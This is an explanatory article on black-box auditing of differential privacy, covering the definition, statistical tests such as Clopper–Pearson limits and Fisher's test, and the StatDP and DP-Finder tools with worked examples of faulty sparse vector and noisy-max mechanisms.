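# Black-Box Auditing of Differential Privacy

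## Differential privacy and what a black-box test of it can show

Differential privacy is a mathematical property of programs that compute results from personal data. A program with this property produces nearly the same distribution of results whether or not any one person's record is included, so the results reveal little about that person. The U.S. Census Bureau, Apple, Google and Microsoft have adopted it. In black-box auditing, an auditor tests for the property from outside by running the program many times on chosen inputs, counting the outputs, and checking whether the counts are compatible with what the program's makers promise.

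Differential privacy is hard to get right. Experts have published algorithms with privacy errors, and programmers can introduce errors when they implement a correct algorithm. Outsiders often have only the claim of privacy to rely on. In 2025, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, finalized guidelines for judging such claims. It gave the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in the database.

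### The definition

A *mechanism* is a randomized program that takes a dataset, releases an output, and comes with a claim of differential privacy. Two datasets are *neighbouring* when they differ in one person's record. Depending on the convention, a neighbour either has one record more or fewer, or has the same number of records with one replaced. The convention is part of the claim, and an auditor has to settle it before starting, as *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026) points out.

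An *event* is a set of possible outputs, such as "the released number is below 1". A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and for every event E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how many times as likely an event can be on one dataset as on its neighbour. The limit is e^0.5, or about 1.65, at ε = 0.5 and about 7.4 at ε = 2, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small extra probability by which an event may exceed the ε bound. The guarantee is called *pure* differential privacy when δ is zero and *approximate* differential privacy when δ is above zero.

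Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the pure version in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, under the name ε-indistinguishability. They also explained why it bounds the ratio of two probabilities and not their difference. A mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record exposes somebody every time it runs. Yet changing one record shifts the probability of any event by at most 1/n, which is tiny in a large dataset, so a bound on the difference could allow this mechanism. A bound on the ratio rules it out, because the published record has probability zero on a neighbouring dataset where that person's record is different. The same mechanism satisfies the approximate definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so a useful δ has to be far smaller than 1/n.

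### A noisy count, correct and broken

The *sensitivity* of a query is the most that its true answer can change between neighbouring datasets. A count of people with some property has sensitivity 1. A histogram, which sorts people into bins and counts each bin, has sensitivity 1 if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one person. If they differ by replacing one person, its sensitivity is 2, because the replacement can lower one bin's count by 1 and raise another's by 1.

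Dwork and colleagues proved that adding noise in proportion to the sensitivity is enough for privacy. The *Laplace mechanism* computes the true answer and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is exp(−|y|/b)/(2b), where b is the scale of the noise. This density peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. When the true answer moves by the full sensitivity Δ, the density at any given output changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Setting b = Δ/ε makes this factor e^ε, the bound in the definition of pure differential privacy.

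Suppose a mechanism with a claimed ε of 0.5 releases the number of people in a dataset who have a certain illness. The true count is 1 on D and 2 on D′, which contains one more patient. The sensitivity is 1, so the correct noise has scale 1/0.5 = 2. If the programmer multiplies by ε instead of dividing by it, the noise has scale 0.5. The program still runs, and its answers look better because they are closer to the true count, but its actual ε is 1/0.5 = 2.

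The event "output below 1" exposes the fault. On D, the noise is equally likely to lower or raise the count, so the event has probability 0.5 at any noise scale. On D′, the noise must fall below −1, which happens with probability ½·e^(−1/b).

| Version | Noise scale | Probability of "below 1" when the count is 1 | Probability of "below 1" when the count is 2 | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
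| Correct | 2 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.5 |
| Broken | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.068 | 2 |

For this event, the ratio is the largest the noise allows, so its logarithm equals the mechanism's true ε. For most events, the logarithm is less than ε.

### The three parts of an audit

An auditor with *black-box access* chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but not the code or the program's internal state. The auditor therefore has no formula for these probabilities and must estimate them by counting outputs over many runs. In *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018) framed auditing as a search for a *counterexample*, a pair of neighbouring datasets and an event that together break the claimed bound. Later audits follow the same steps, in which the auditor chooses a pair and an event, then bounds the event's probability on each dataset.

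A test misses the fault if the pair or event is poorly chosen. If D′ differs from D only by a healthy person, both counts are 1, so the outputs have the same distribution and every event has the same probability under both. With the right pair but the event "output above 0", the broken mechanism gives probabilities of 0.932 and 0.991. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.06, which wrongly suggests excellent privacy.

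Auditors therefore try many candidates and keep the one that looks worst. But among a hundred harmless events, a few will look bad by luck. To avoid being misled by these, Ding and colleagues choose the pair and event using one batch of outputs, then run the real test on fresh ones. D'Silva and colleagues also use separate outputs to select an event and to test it.

The auditor uses an ordinary statistical test to compare p₁, the probability of the event on D, with p₂, its probability on D′. The *null hypothesis*, which the test tries to overturn, is that the mechanism satisfies its privacy guarantee for this event, meaning that p₁ ≤ e^ε·p₂. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (Ding, 2019), a talk on the same work, defines the *p-value* as the probability of seeing a sample at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability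 that the mechanism is private. The auditor rejects the privacy claim when the p-value is no higher than a level fixed in advance, commonly 0.05 or 0.01. That level caps the rate of *false alarms*, in which the test rejects a mechanism that does satisfy its guarantee.

After 1,000 runs on each dataset, the broken mechanism yields about 500 outputs below 1 on D and about 68 on D′. If the claim of ε = 0.5 were true, 68 such outputs on D′ would imply at most about 1.65 × 68 = 112 on D. The difference between 112 and 500 is too large to attribute to chance, and the p-value is practically zero. The correct mechanism yields about 500 on D and 303 on D′. Since 1.65 × 303 is 500, these counts are at the limit of what the claim allows and give no grounds for rejecting it.

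### From counts to a lower bound on ε

An auditor can use a p-value to decide whether to reject one value of ε. Many audits report a more informative result, the *empirical lower bound*, which is the largest ε that the observed outputs rule out at a stated confidence. To compute it, the auditor needs a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂ that each hold with high probability.

The usual tool is the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, an exact confidence interval for a probability, computed from a count of successes. Its inventors, Clopper and Pearson (1934), explained in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* that, over repeated samples, the limits contain the true proportion in a specified percentage of cases. Suppose the event occurred v times in r independent runs. The lower limit, in the form used in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), is the largest probability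 p at which the chance of v or more occurrences is at most β. The upper limit is the smallest p at which the chance of v or fewer occurrences is at most β.

With β = 0.025, the 500 hits in 1,000 runs on D give a lower limit of 0.469. If p₁ were any smaller than that, 500 or more hits would turn up in fewer than one experiment in forty. The 68 hits on D′ give an upper limit of 0.085. Each limit fails with probability at most 2.5 per cent, so both hold together with probability at least 95 per cent. The lower bound on ε is then

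ln(0.469 / 0.085) ≈ 1.7.

The lower bound is well above the claimed ε of 0.5, so the data refute the claim. It is below the true value of 2 because both limits allow for chance variation in the counts. The same allowance keeps the test from wrongly rejecting the correct mechanism, whose counts of 500 and 303 give limits of 0.469 and 0.332 and a lower bound of only 0.34. When the claim includes a δ above zero, D'Silva and colleagues subtract δ from the lower limit before dividing. If the lower limit is no larger than δ, the event gives no positive bound.

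Approximate intervals would be narrower, but according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), exact intervals are attractive because their coverage never drops below the stated level, which is why some regulators require them. Exact intervals also suit audits unusually well because independent runs with a yes-or-no outcome follow the binomial distribution exactly, so the calculation doesn't need to approximate the mechanism's behavior.

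The number of runs limits how large a lower bound on ε an audit can establish. If the event had occurred in all 1,000 runs on D and in none on D′, the limits would be 0.9963 and 0.0037, and the lower bound on ε would be about 5.6. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, an audit could not establish a higher bound even for a mechanism that published the raw data.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) shows that the calculation can also be 
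framed as a guessing game. A coin flip decides whether the mechanism runs on one dataset or on its neighbour, and the auditor guesses which from the output, then counts right and wrong guesses instead of events. In the noisy count, the rule "guess D whenever the output is below 1" is right in half of the runs on D and wrong in 6.8 per cent of the runs on D′. Differential privacy limits how well any such rule can do, so a rule that exceeds the limit is a counterexample.

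### Why a test can refute but not certify

The definition applies to every neighbouring pair and every event, so one counterexample is enough to refute a claim, within the stated confidence. An audit that finds none has checked only the pairs and events tested. D'Silva and colleagues call such a result inconclusive and "never a certificate of privacy". The mechanism may be sound, a worse pair or event may exist, or the auditor may have stopped too early.

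Ding and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a mechanism whose designers claim ε = 0.7, where the test rules out 0.4 but cannot rule out 0.5. The mechanism may be more private than claimed, or the search may have missed the event that would have shown its real ε, and the p-values cannot distinguish between the two.

D'Silva and colleagues' audit of PrivDPR, a published mechanism that releases a synthetic graph in place of a real network, suggests that this worry is a practical one. PrivDPR's claimed guarantee was ε = 0.1 with δ = 0.00001, for networks that differ in the links of one member. The auditors ran the original code 200 times to select a test and 200 more times to apply it, on six pairs of networks, two of them built from real social-media data. Counting the links in the released graph refuted the claim on all six pairs. But the highest PageRank score, a measure of a member's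 importance in the network, missed the violation on one of the artificial pairs, and the largest number of links that any member had missed it on one of the real pairs.

Their 99 per cent confidence applies to each test separately, not to all of them together, so a single narrow rejection would deserve some caution. Six rejections out of six are unlikely to be due to chance. The simplest case they describe compares a star-shaped network with a network of the same members and no links. The code consistently released a non-empty graph for the first and an empty one for the second, so anyone could easily tell the two apart.

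The rarer a violation is, the more runs an auditor needs to detect it. Ding and colleagues describe a mechanism that always outputs 0 on D′, but on D outputs 1 with probability e^−9, about once in 8,100 runs, and otherwise outputs 0. It breaks pure differential privacy for every ε, since an output of 1 is impossible on D′, though a δ above zero permits rare violations of this kind. An auditor with 1,000 runs on D will see only zeros almost nine times in ten. With Clopper–Pearson limits, some 100,000 runs on each dataset give about an even chance of refuting ε = 0.5. The billions of runs that Ding and colleagues say are needed become necessary only when the claimed ε is around 11 or higher.

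More computing time does not fully remove the difficulty. In *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, Shi and Ma (2025) studied the testing of a single fixed pair, a much smaller task than testing the full guarantee. They proved that, without assumptions about the output distributions, an auditor with a low false-alarm rate must have a high miss rate for some mechanisms, however many runs it uses. For example, an auditor that rejects sound mechanisms at most 5 per cent of the time will pass some unsound ones about 95 per cent of the time. Such a mechanism might mark the dataset it ran on in the last digits of its output, by a rule the auditor would have to guess. Gilbert and McMillan had argued in 2018 that finite samples cannot fully verify the property. Shi and Ma also showed that an auditor can keep false alarms rare and catch violations that are not too slight if the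 ratio of the two output densities only rises or only falls as the output grows, as it does for Laplace noise of a fixed scale.

*Formal verification* works from the program's code and tries to prove that the inequality holds for all neighbouring pairs and all events, which sampling cannot do. It requires access to the code, and often a restricted programming language or a proof written by the developer. Ding notes that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program, and that most verification methods overestimate the privacy cost, so a correct program may fail verification. A black-box test has none of these requirements and examines the software as it runs, but it can at most find a counterexample.

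## StatDP: finding counterexamples by counting outputs

Ding and colleagues wrote StatDP, a program that searches for counterexamples to claims of differential privacy. Given an implementation of a mechanism and its claimed ε, StatDP looks for a pair of short inputs and an event that together violate the claim. They built it for developers, who could try variations of an algorithm, discard the incorrect ones before spending time on a proof, and trace a counterexample through the code to find the error. Five of their eleven test cases are versions of the sparse vector technique, an algorithm that researchers had repeatedly published in incorrect forms.

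### The sparse vector technique and its faulty variants

The sparse vector technique takes a list of numerical queries and reports whether each answer is above or below a public threshold. It adds Laplace noise once to the threshold, adds fresh noise to every answer, compares the two, and stops after a fixed number N of "above" reports. Only "above" reports use up the privacy budget ε, so an analyst can ask thousands of queries when few of them come out above.

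The reason is the noise on the threshold. Suppose every query has sensitivity 1 and every report is "below". On the neighbouring dataset each answer may be higher by 1, which makes "below" less likely, but a noisy threshold that is also higher by 1 offsets all of these changes at once. With threshold noise of scale 1/ε₁, any noisy threshold is at most e^ε₁ times as likely as one lying 1 higher. The whole run of "below" reports therefore uses ε₁ of the privacy budget, however long it is. For an "above" report, the higher threshold widens the gap instead. The threshold has moved up by 1 and the answer may have moved down by 1, so the noise on that answer has to cover a distance of 2. If that noise has scale 2N/ε₂, each "above" report uses ε₂/N of the budget and all N of them use ε₂, which brings the total to ε₁ + ε₂.

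In *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, Lyu, Su and Li (2016) compared six published or proposed versions of the technique and showed that four lack the privacy their authors claimed. One of the four, from Stoddard and colleagues (2014), adds no noise to the answers and does not limit the number of "above" reports. Two queries with a threshold of 0 are enough to refute it. Their answers are 0 and 1 on D, and 1 and 0 on D′, and the event is the output "below, then above". On D the event occurs whenever the noisy threshold falls between 0 and 1. On D′ the noisy threshold would have to be greater than 1 and no greater than 0, which is impossible. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore infinite, so this version does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε.

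The mistake in that version's proof was easy to make. Raising the threshold protects the "below" reports and lowering it would protect the "above" reports, so neither kind alone appears to add privacy loss. But an output usually contains both, and the threshold cannot be raised and lowered at once. Chen and colleagues made the same mistake in 2015 in a version that kept some noise on the answers but did not limit the number of "above" reports.

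Lee and Clifton's version of 2014 kept the limit but left N out of the noise scale. They spent a quarter of ε on the threshold and gave the answers noise of scale 4/(3ε). Covering a distance of 2 with that noise costs 1.5ε for each "above" report, and the total comes to

ε/4 + 1.5·N·ε = (1 + 6N)/4 · ε.

They used it to find sets of items that often occur together. In this task, all answers move in the same direction between neighbouring datasets, so the bound on privacy loss falls to (1 + 3N)/4 times ε. N ranged from 50 to 400 in that work, so the guarantee is still between 38 and 300 times weaker than claimed.

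The fourth faulty version comes from Roth's 2011 lecture notes. When a noisy answer exceeds the noisy threshold, this version releases the noisy answer instead of the word "above". If the released number is 3, everyone learns that the noisy threshold was at most 3. The "below" reports add no privacy loss only if the threshold stays hidden, so in this version they do add to the loss.

Several of these mistakes made the results look better than they were. According to Lyu and colleagues, a correct version would have made the data-mining applications significantly less accurate, which invalidates their reported gains. The mistakes were also hard to correct. Chen and Machanavajjhala, who in 2015 were the first to point out errors in some of the variants, gave an incorrect proof of their own. Lyu and colleagues noticed the error only because the same argument would have implied that the version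 they had just proved private was not private.

### From seven input patterns to one event

Most of these mechanisms use a dataset only through the answers to a list of queries, so StatDP gives them the answers directly. The user specifies how the answers can differ between neighbouring datasets, and StatDP tries the patterns that fit, once with five answers and once with ten.

| Pattern | Answers on D | Answers on D′ |
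|---|---|---|
| One above | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| One below | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| One above, rest below | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One below, rest above | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Half and half | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| All above or all below | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| X shape | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |

The first two patterns suit a histogram in which one person affects one bin. The other five suit mechanisms such as the sparse vector technique, where one person can shift every answer by 1. No theorem guarantees that the worst pair follows one of these patterns. Ding and colleagues picked the patterns by hand, partly so that a developer could trace them through the code. They report that the patterns work "surprisingly well".

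Some mechanisms need further arguments, such as the threshold and the limit N. StatDP sets them by *symbolic execution*, a software testing method that runs a program with algebraic symbols in place of some inputs and collects the conditions under which it takes each branch. StatDP sets all noise to zero, follows the program on both datasets together, and uses a constraint solver to find arguments that send the two runs down different branches as often as possible, on the idea that diverging branches use up more privacy. If the answers are all 1 on D and all 2 on D′, the solver returns a threshold between 1 and 2, so every comparison gives a different result on the two datasets. When an argument affects the amount of noise, StatDP gives priority to the value that produces the least noise, which is 1 for the limit N. Ding and colleagues call the method "semi-black-box" because this step uses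 the mechanism's Python source.

The candidate events depend on the form of the output:

- For a single number, the events are intervals, such as "below 0" or "between 1.2 and 2".
- For a list of numbers, they are intervals for each entry and for the average, the smallest and the largest entry.
- For a list of categories, such as "above" and "below", StatDP counts how often each category occurs. It also counts the places where the list differs from the one that the mechanism produces with its noise switched off.
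- A list of variable length adds one event for each possible length.
- A mixed list combines conditions of both kinds, as in "nine 'below' reports and a last entry between −2.4 and 2.4".

The comparison with a noiseless output is a second departure from strict black-box access, because an outside auditor could rarely turn off the noise in a finished service.

For every pair of inputs, StatDP runs the mechanism 100,000 times on each input, counts how often each event occurs, and computes a p-value. It skips events that occur too rarely to judge, which means fewer than 0.001·n·e^ε times in total across both inputs, where n is the number of runs on each input. At ε = 0.5, an event must occur at least 165 times. StatDP uses the pair and event with the lowest p-value in the next stage.

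That lowest p-value is weak evidence because it comes from the event that looked worst in one batch of outputs, partly by luck. Suppose a correct mechanism had 100 independent candidate events, each exactly at the limit its claim allows. The chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.05 or less is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. A real search can be much larger, since endpoints in steps of 0.2 between −5 and 5 give 1,275 intervals. StatDP therefore runs the mechanism another 500,000 times on each input in the winning pair and computes the final p-value from these runs alone.

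The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of candidates, needs no fresh runs. But with over a thousand overlapping intervals, it would greatly weaken the evidence. Fresh runs are the better choice here because a short program takes little compute to run.

### The thinning test

The test checks whether two counts are compatible with the null hypothesis p₁ ≤ e^ε·p₂. Let c₁ be the number of hits, meaning runs in which the event occurs, among the n runs on D, and let c₂ be the number among the n runs on D′. Standard tests check whether two probabilities are equal, so they don't directly apply to a hypothesis with the factor e^ε. Ding and colleagues remove this factor by keeping each of the c₁ hits independently with probability e^−ε. The number they keep, c̃₁, is a draw from the binomial distribution with c₁ trials and success probability e^−ε.

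A short argument shows what this *thinning* achieves. A run on D ends as a kept hit if the event occurs, which has probability p₁, and the coin then keeps it, which has probability e^−ε. Each run therefore gives a kept hit with probability p₁·e^−ε, independently of the others, so the two counts have the distributions

c̃₁ ~ Binomial(n, p₁·e^−ε) and c₂ ~ Binomial(n, p₂).

Dividing both sides of the null hypothesis by e^ε gives p₁·e^−ε ≤ p₂. Both sides are now binomial probabilities, and they are equal at the limit of the privacy claim.

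*Fisher's exact test* handles this comparison without an estimate of either probability. Suppose that both probabilities equal some unknown p, and let s = c̃₁ + c₂ be the total number of hits. The probability of k hits in the first group and s − k in the second is

C(n, k) · C(n, s − k) · p^s · (1 − p)^(2n − s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The factors that contain p are the same for every k. They cancel as soon as the total s is given, which leaves

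Pr[k hits in the first group, given s] = C(n, k) · C(n, s − k) / C(2n, s).

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes the number of red balls among s drawn from an urn with n red and n white ones. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over all k ≥ c̃₁. If the first probability is smaller than the second, a high first count is even less likely than the formula gives, so the test is conservative.

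In the noisy count with a claimed ε of 0.5, 1,000 runs on D gave about 500 hits. Thinning keeps a fraction e^−0.5, or 0.607, of them, which leaves about 303. The correct mechanism has about 303 hits on D′, and Fisher's test of 303 against 303 gives a p-value of 0.52. The broken mechanism has about 68 hits on D′, and testing 303 against 68 gives a p-value of roughly 3 × 10^−44. Larger values of ε thin the 500 hits more, but the test still rejects the broken mechanism at the 5 per cent level up to about ε = 1.7. The Clopper–Pearson limits gave nearly the same lower bound from the same counts.

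The coin tosses add their own randomness. With 500 hits, the number kept has a standard deviation of about 11. For the correct mechanism, keeping 290 hits would give a p-value of 0.75 and keeping 315 would give 0.30, though the underlying data are the same. StatDP therefore thins the count several times and averages the p-values.

This average is not strictly a p-value. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) cites a result by Rüschendorf that the average of several valid p-values need not be valid, but twice the average always is. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a simple example. If U is a p-value spread evenly between 0 and 1, then so is 1 − U, and their average is always 0.5. A test at level 0.5 that used this average would reject every time, twice as often as it should.

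Repeated thinnings are a milder case because they all start from the same two counts, so their p-values tend to be high or low together. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022), which studies a similar kind of averaging, suggests that the average could often be more conservative than the p-values it combines. StatDP's real false-alarm rate may well be below the nominal 5 per cent, but the general theory guarantees only that it is at most 10 per cent, unless the user doubles the reported value. Doubling a value like 3 × 10^−44 would not change the conclusion, so this matters only for values near the 5 per cent threshold.

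StatDP also runs the test with D and D′ swapped and reports the smaller of the two results. Taking the smaller one could in principle raise the false-alarm rate again, but the effect is slight because, for any ε above zero, an event's probabilities cannot be at the privacy limit in both directions.

### What the experiments found

Ding and colleagues set each mechanism's claimed ε to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, and tested a range of ε values for each claim. As the tested ε increases, the p-value stays near zero while the data rule that value out, then rises. They treat the last value before the rise as a lower bound on the true ε. Computing the p-value for one tested ε took between 1.6 and 23 seconds on a machine with 32 logical cores.

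The StatDP evaluation begins with *report noisy max*, which identifies the largest of several counts. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count and releases the position of the highest result. Adding up the privacy loss for each noisy count would give a total of ε/2 per count, but a tighter proof shows that the total is only ε, however many counts there are. For the correct version, the p-value curves rise just below the claimed values of ε.

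A faulty version releases the highest noisy value instead of its position. For a claimed ε of 1.5, StatDP's counterexample consists of five counts that are all 1 on D and all 0 on D′, with the event "output below 0". This event occurs only if all five noisy counts are below 0. On D′ each noisy count is below 0 with probability 0.5, so the event has probability 0.5^5, or 0.031. On D each noise term must fall below −1. At a noise scale of 2/1.5 this has probability ½·e^−0.75, or 0.236, so the event has probability 0.236^5, or 0.00073.

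The ratio is e^3.75, or about 43, while the claimed limit is e^1.5, or about 4.5. The clever proof no longer applies, so each of the five counts again adds ε/2, or 0.75, to the exponent. Running the algorithm 500,000 times on each database should give about 15,600 hits on D′ and 370 on D. Thinning the larger number leaves about 3,490, still more than nine times the smaller. The correct version is safe on this pair because adding 1 to every count does not change which one is likely to have the largest noisy value.

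Ding and colleagues wanted short inputs so that a developer could check all of this by hand, and here a developer can. The developer still has to find the faulty line. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* describes StatDP and its successors as strong at finding inputs that trigger a violation, and addresses the separate problem of locating the bug.

The same fault is worse with exponential noise, which is never negative. If all counts are 1, the highest noisy value cannot be below 1, but with counts of 0 and a claimed ε of 1.5 it falls below 1 in about 4 per cent of runs, so the algorithm is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε. For claims of 0.7 and 1.5, the p-value was zero for every ε tested, up to 2.2.

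For the histogram, Ding and colleagues planted the same error as in the noisy count, using a noise scale of ε instead of 1/ε. StatDP rejected the claimed ε values of 0.2 and 0.7, for which the true values are 5 and 1.4. At a claimed ε of 1.5, the error adds more noise than necessary, and the true ε is 0.67. The curve rose at about 0.6, so StatDP did not reject this claim, which the code satisfies despite the bug. An auditor who tested only that setting would have missed the bug.

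The sparse vector results are the best evidence of how close the lower bounds come to the true privacy loss, because the exact loss of Lee and Clifton's version is known. StatDP set N to 1, which makes the true loss 1.75 times the claimed loss.

| | Claimed ε 0.2 | Claimed ε 0.7 | Claimed ε 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Clifton's version: true ε | 0.35 | 1.225 | 2.625 |
| Lee and Clifton's version: curve rises at | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
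| Chen and colleagues' version: true ε | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Chen and colleagues' version: ruled out up to | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

For Lee and Clifton's version, the bounds reach between 86 and 90 per cent of the true privacy loss, a good result for a search that does not use the algorithm's proof. However, setting N = 1 made the violation look small. The noise in that version does not depend on N, so a small N does not make the output more precise. At N = 10, the true privacy loss would have been more than 15 times the claimed loss.

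Short inputs had a similar effect on Chen and colleagues' version. Its privacy loss is infinite only in the sense that it grows without limit as the list of queries gets longer. Each noisy answer adds at most half the claimed ε, so a test on ten answers could have found a loss of at most five times the claim, which is 1.0 in the first column of the table.

Of the other two faulty versions, Stoddard and colleagues' was the easiest to detect. It adds no noise to the answers, and its p-value stayed at zero. Roth's was the hardest, because its violations occur with very low probability. This made the curves ragged, but they still rose later than the claimed values. Roth's version was also the slowest to test, at 23 seconds per point, because a mixture of words and numbers produces many more candidate events. The correct sparse vector technique passed, with curves rising close to the claimed values.

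### Violations that StatDP misses

Ding and colleagues list several kinds of fault that their tool will probably not find, beginning with rare ones. Suppose that one output of a mechanism is impossible on D′ and has probability 10^−9 on D. The chance of seeing that output at least once in 500,000 runs on D is 0.05 per cent. To bring the p-value below 0.05 at a tested ε of 0.5, StatDP would need to see this output eight or nine times, which would take eight or nine billion runs on each side. StatDP also leaves out events seen too rarely, and its cut-off grows in proportion to the number of runs, so longer runs alone would never bring this event into the final test.

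In *CheckDP*, a follow-up from largely the same group, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2020) ran StatDP at its default settings on nine faulty mechanisms. It found counterexamples for six unaided, in 4 to 16 seconds each. It found one for a seventh, which released an exact sum in a seldom-used branch, only after they set the extra arguments by hand. It failed on the other two after hours of searching, and they confirmed the failures with 1,000 times the default number of samples.

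One of these was a sparse vector variant whose faulty branch seldom runs. The other was a sparse vector mechanism with a true ε of 1.1 and a claimed ε of 1. That gap is small, but counting can detect it if the right event is common enough. For an event with probability 0.01 on D′ and e^1.1 times as much on D, 500,000 runs on each input would give about 5,530 hits on D after thinning and 5,000 on D′, a difference of five standard deviations. Since a thousandfold increase in samples did not help, the more likely cause is the fixed list of inputs and events, which may have contained no candidate close enough to the worst case. Later tools relax this restriction. DP-Sniper, for instance, lets a classifier choose the event.

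CheckDP, which analyses source code instead of sampling, found a counterexample for each of the nine mechanisms within 15 seconds, but the user has to write the mechanism in CheckDP's own language. Wang and colleagues concede that sampling has the advantage of not depending on any one proof technique.

A fixed set of test inputs also offers no protection against a dishonest developer, and Ding and colleagues explicitly rule out using StatDP for that purpose. A program that adds proper noise to lists of five and ten answers, but none to lists of six, would pass every test that StatDP runs by default.

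Large inputs are a further obstacle, because the tool depends on running the mechanism hundreds of thousands of times. *PyStatDP*, a fork of the code described on its PyPI page, has the same default numbers of runs. Its developers wanted to explore running it automatically as part of software projects' routine checks. Lau and Passerat-Palmbach (2021), in *Statistical Privacy Guarantees of Machine Learning Preprocessing Techniques*, extended that fork to machine learning. Their mechanism trains a model on a dataset and predicts the outcome for a few test cases, so every run requires training a model. The neighbouring dataset lacks one row or a small group of rows.

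Lau and Passerat-Palmbach could manage enough runs only for predictions on about three test cases, and they measured an ε above zero only when the claimed ε was far greater than 1. The measured value was about 0.5 per cent of the theoretical one. They regard that as reasonable for a method so easy to set up, and they used it mainly to compare ways of preparing data. For example, copying records from the rarer group before training raised the measured ε.

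One of their results is a reason to be cautious about low readings. A model trained with no privacy protection had a measured ε of 0, the score of a perfectly private mechanism. They suggest that the model had generalized so well that its output did not change with more data. The predictions may instead have changed by amounts too small for the chosen events to capture.

StatDP is also limited to pure differential privacy because of its thinning test. When δ is above zero, the null hypothesis becomes p₁ ≤ e^ε·p₂ + δ. After thinning, the first probability can exceed the second by up to δ·e^−ε without violating the claim. The two are therefore no longer equal at the boundary of the null hypothesis, so Fisher's test does not fit. Many mechanisms in use are claimed to satisfy only approximate differential privacy. StatDP may correctly reject such a mechanism as a pure one, but that is not evidence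 against the approximate guarantee its makers claimed.

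## DP-Finder: searching for the largest violation by optimization

StatDP gives a p-value for each ε that the user enters, and takes its inputs from a fixed list of patterns. At the same 2018 conference, Bichsel, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *DP-Finder*, presented a search that needs neither a claimed ε nor a list of inputs. It looks for the neighbouring datasets D and D′ and the event E that make the following quantity as large as possible:

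ε(D, D′, E) = ln( Pr[M(D) ∈ E] / Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] ).

Every choice of pair and event gives a lower bound on the mechanism's true ε, and the best possible choice gives the true ε. A value above the claimed ε refutes the claim, and a value just below a proved ε shows that the proved bound is nearly tight. If the largest value found is far below the proved ε, the bound may be loose, and users may be adding more noise than they need.

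Subtracting δ from the first probability extends DP-Finder's objective to approximate differential privacy, which StatDP's thinning test cannot handle. Bichsel and colleagues described this extension but tested only pure differential privacy.

DP-Finder first tried to find the largest violation exactly. It used PSI, a solver that computes the probabilities in a randomized program symbolically, to derive the formulas, and the algebra system Mathematica to maximize them. Even for inputs with two entries, Mathematica had not finished after six hours. DP-Finder therefore estimates the probabilities by sampling and searches a smoothed version of the program. It uses PSI only at the end, to compute the exact ratio for the pair and event the search found.

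### Running both datasets on the same noise

An auditor who runs the mechanism on D and D′ separately introduces two independent sampling errors into the estimated ratio. Bichsel and colleagues use *correlated sampling* to make these errors largely cancel. They draw the noise first, then run the mechanism on both datasets with the same draws.

In the noisy count, the true answers are 1 and 2, and a run is a hit if its output is below 1. Adding noise of 3 to both answers gives 4 and 5, so neither run is a hit. Adding −1.7 gives −0.7 and 0.3, so both are. The two runs differ only when the noise lies between −1 and 0. If a batch contains too many low draws, both hit counts are too high, so their ratio changes much less than either count.

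The *delta method*, which approximates the variance of a function of estimates from its slope, shows how much this saves. A small error in an estimated probability p changes ln p by that error divided by p. For n runs on each dataset and a correlation of ρ between the paired outcomes, this gives

n · Var ≈ a² + b² − 2ρab, with a² = (1 − p₁)/p₁ and b² = (1 − p₂)/p₂,

where Var is the variance of the estimated log ratio. Bichsel and colleagues give an example with probabilities of 3.24 and 3.04 per cent and a correlation of 0.97. Here a² is 29.9 and b² is 31.9. With separate noise ρ is zero and the right-hand side is 61.8, while with shared noise it is 1.89. The variance is about 33 times smaller, so an auditor needs about 33 times fewer runs for the same precision.

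The log ratio in this example is 0.064. The table shows how precisely 10 million runs on each dataset determine it, at 99.9 per cent confidence.

| Method | Noise | Interval for the log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | Separate | 0.024 to 0.103 |
| Normal approximation for each probability | Separate | 0.051 to 0.076 |
| Delta method | Shared | 0.062 to 0.065 |

Only the first interval is guaranteed, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of runs. It is wide because it ignores how rare the event is. Clopper–Pearson limits are also guaranteed, and with this many runs they would nearly match the second row. For the shared noise, Bichsel and colleagues use a formula for the ratio of two correlated normal variables instead of the delta method. Their printed example has an error of only ±0.0002 at 99 per cent confidence, which is more than five times too narrow because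 the calculation squares the variances when it shouldn't. The delta method gives ±0.0011.

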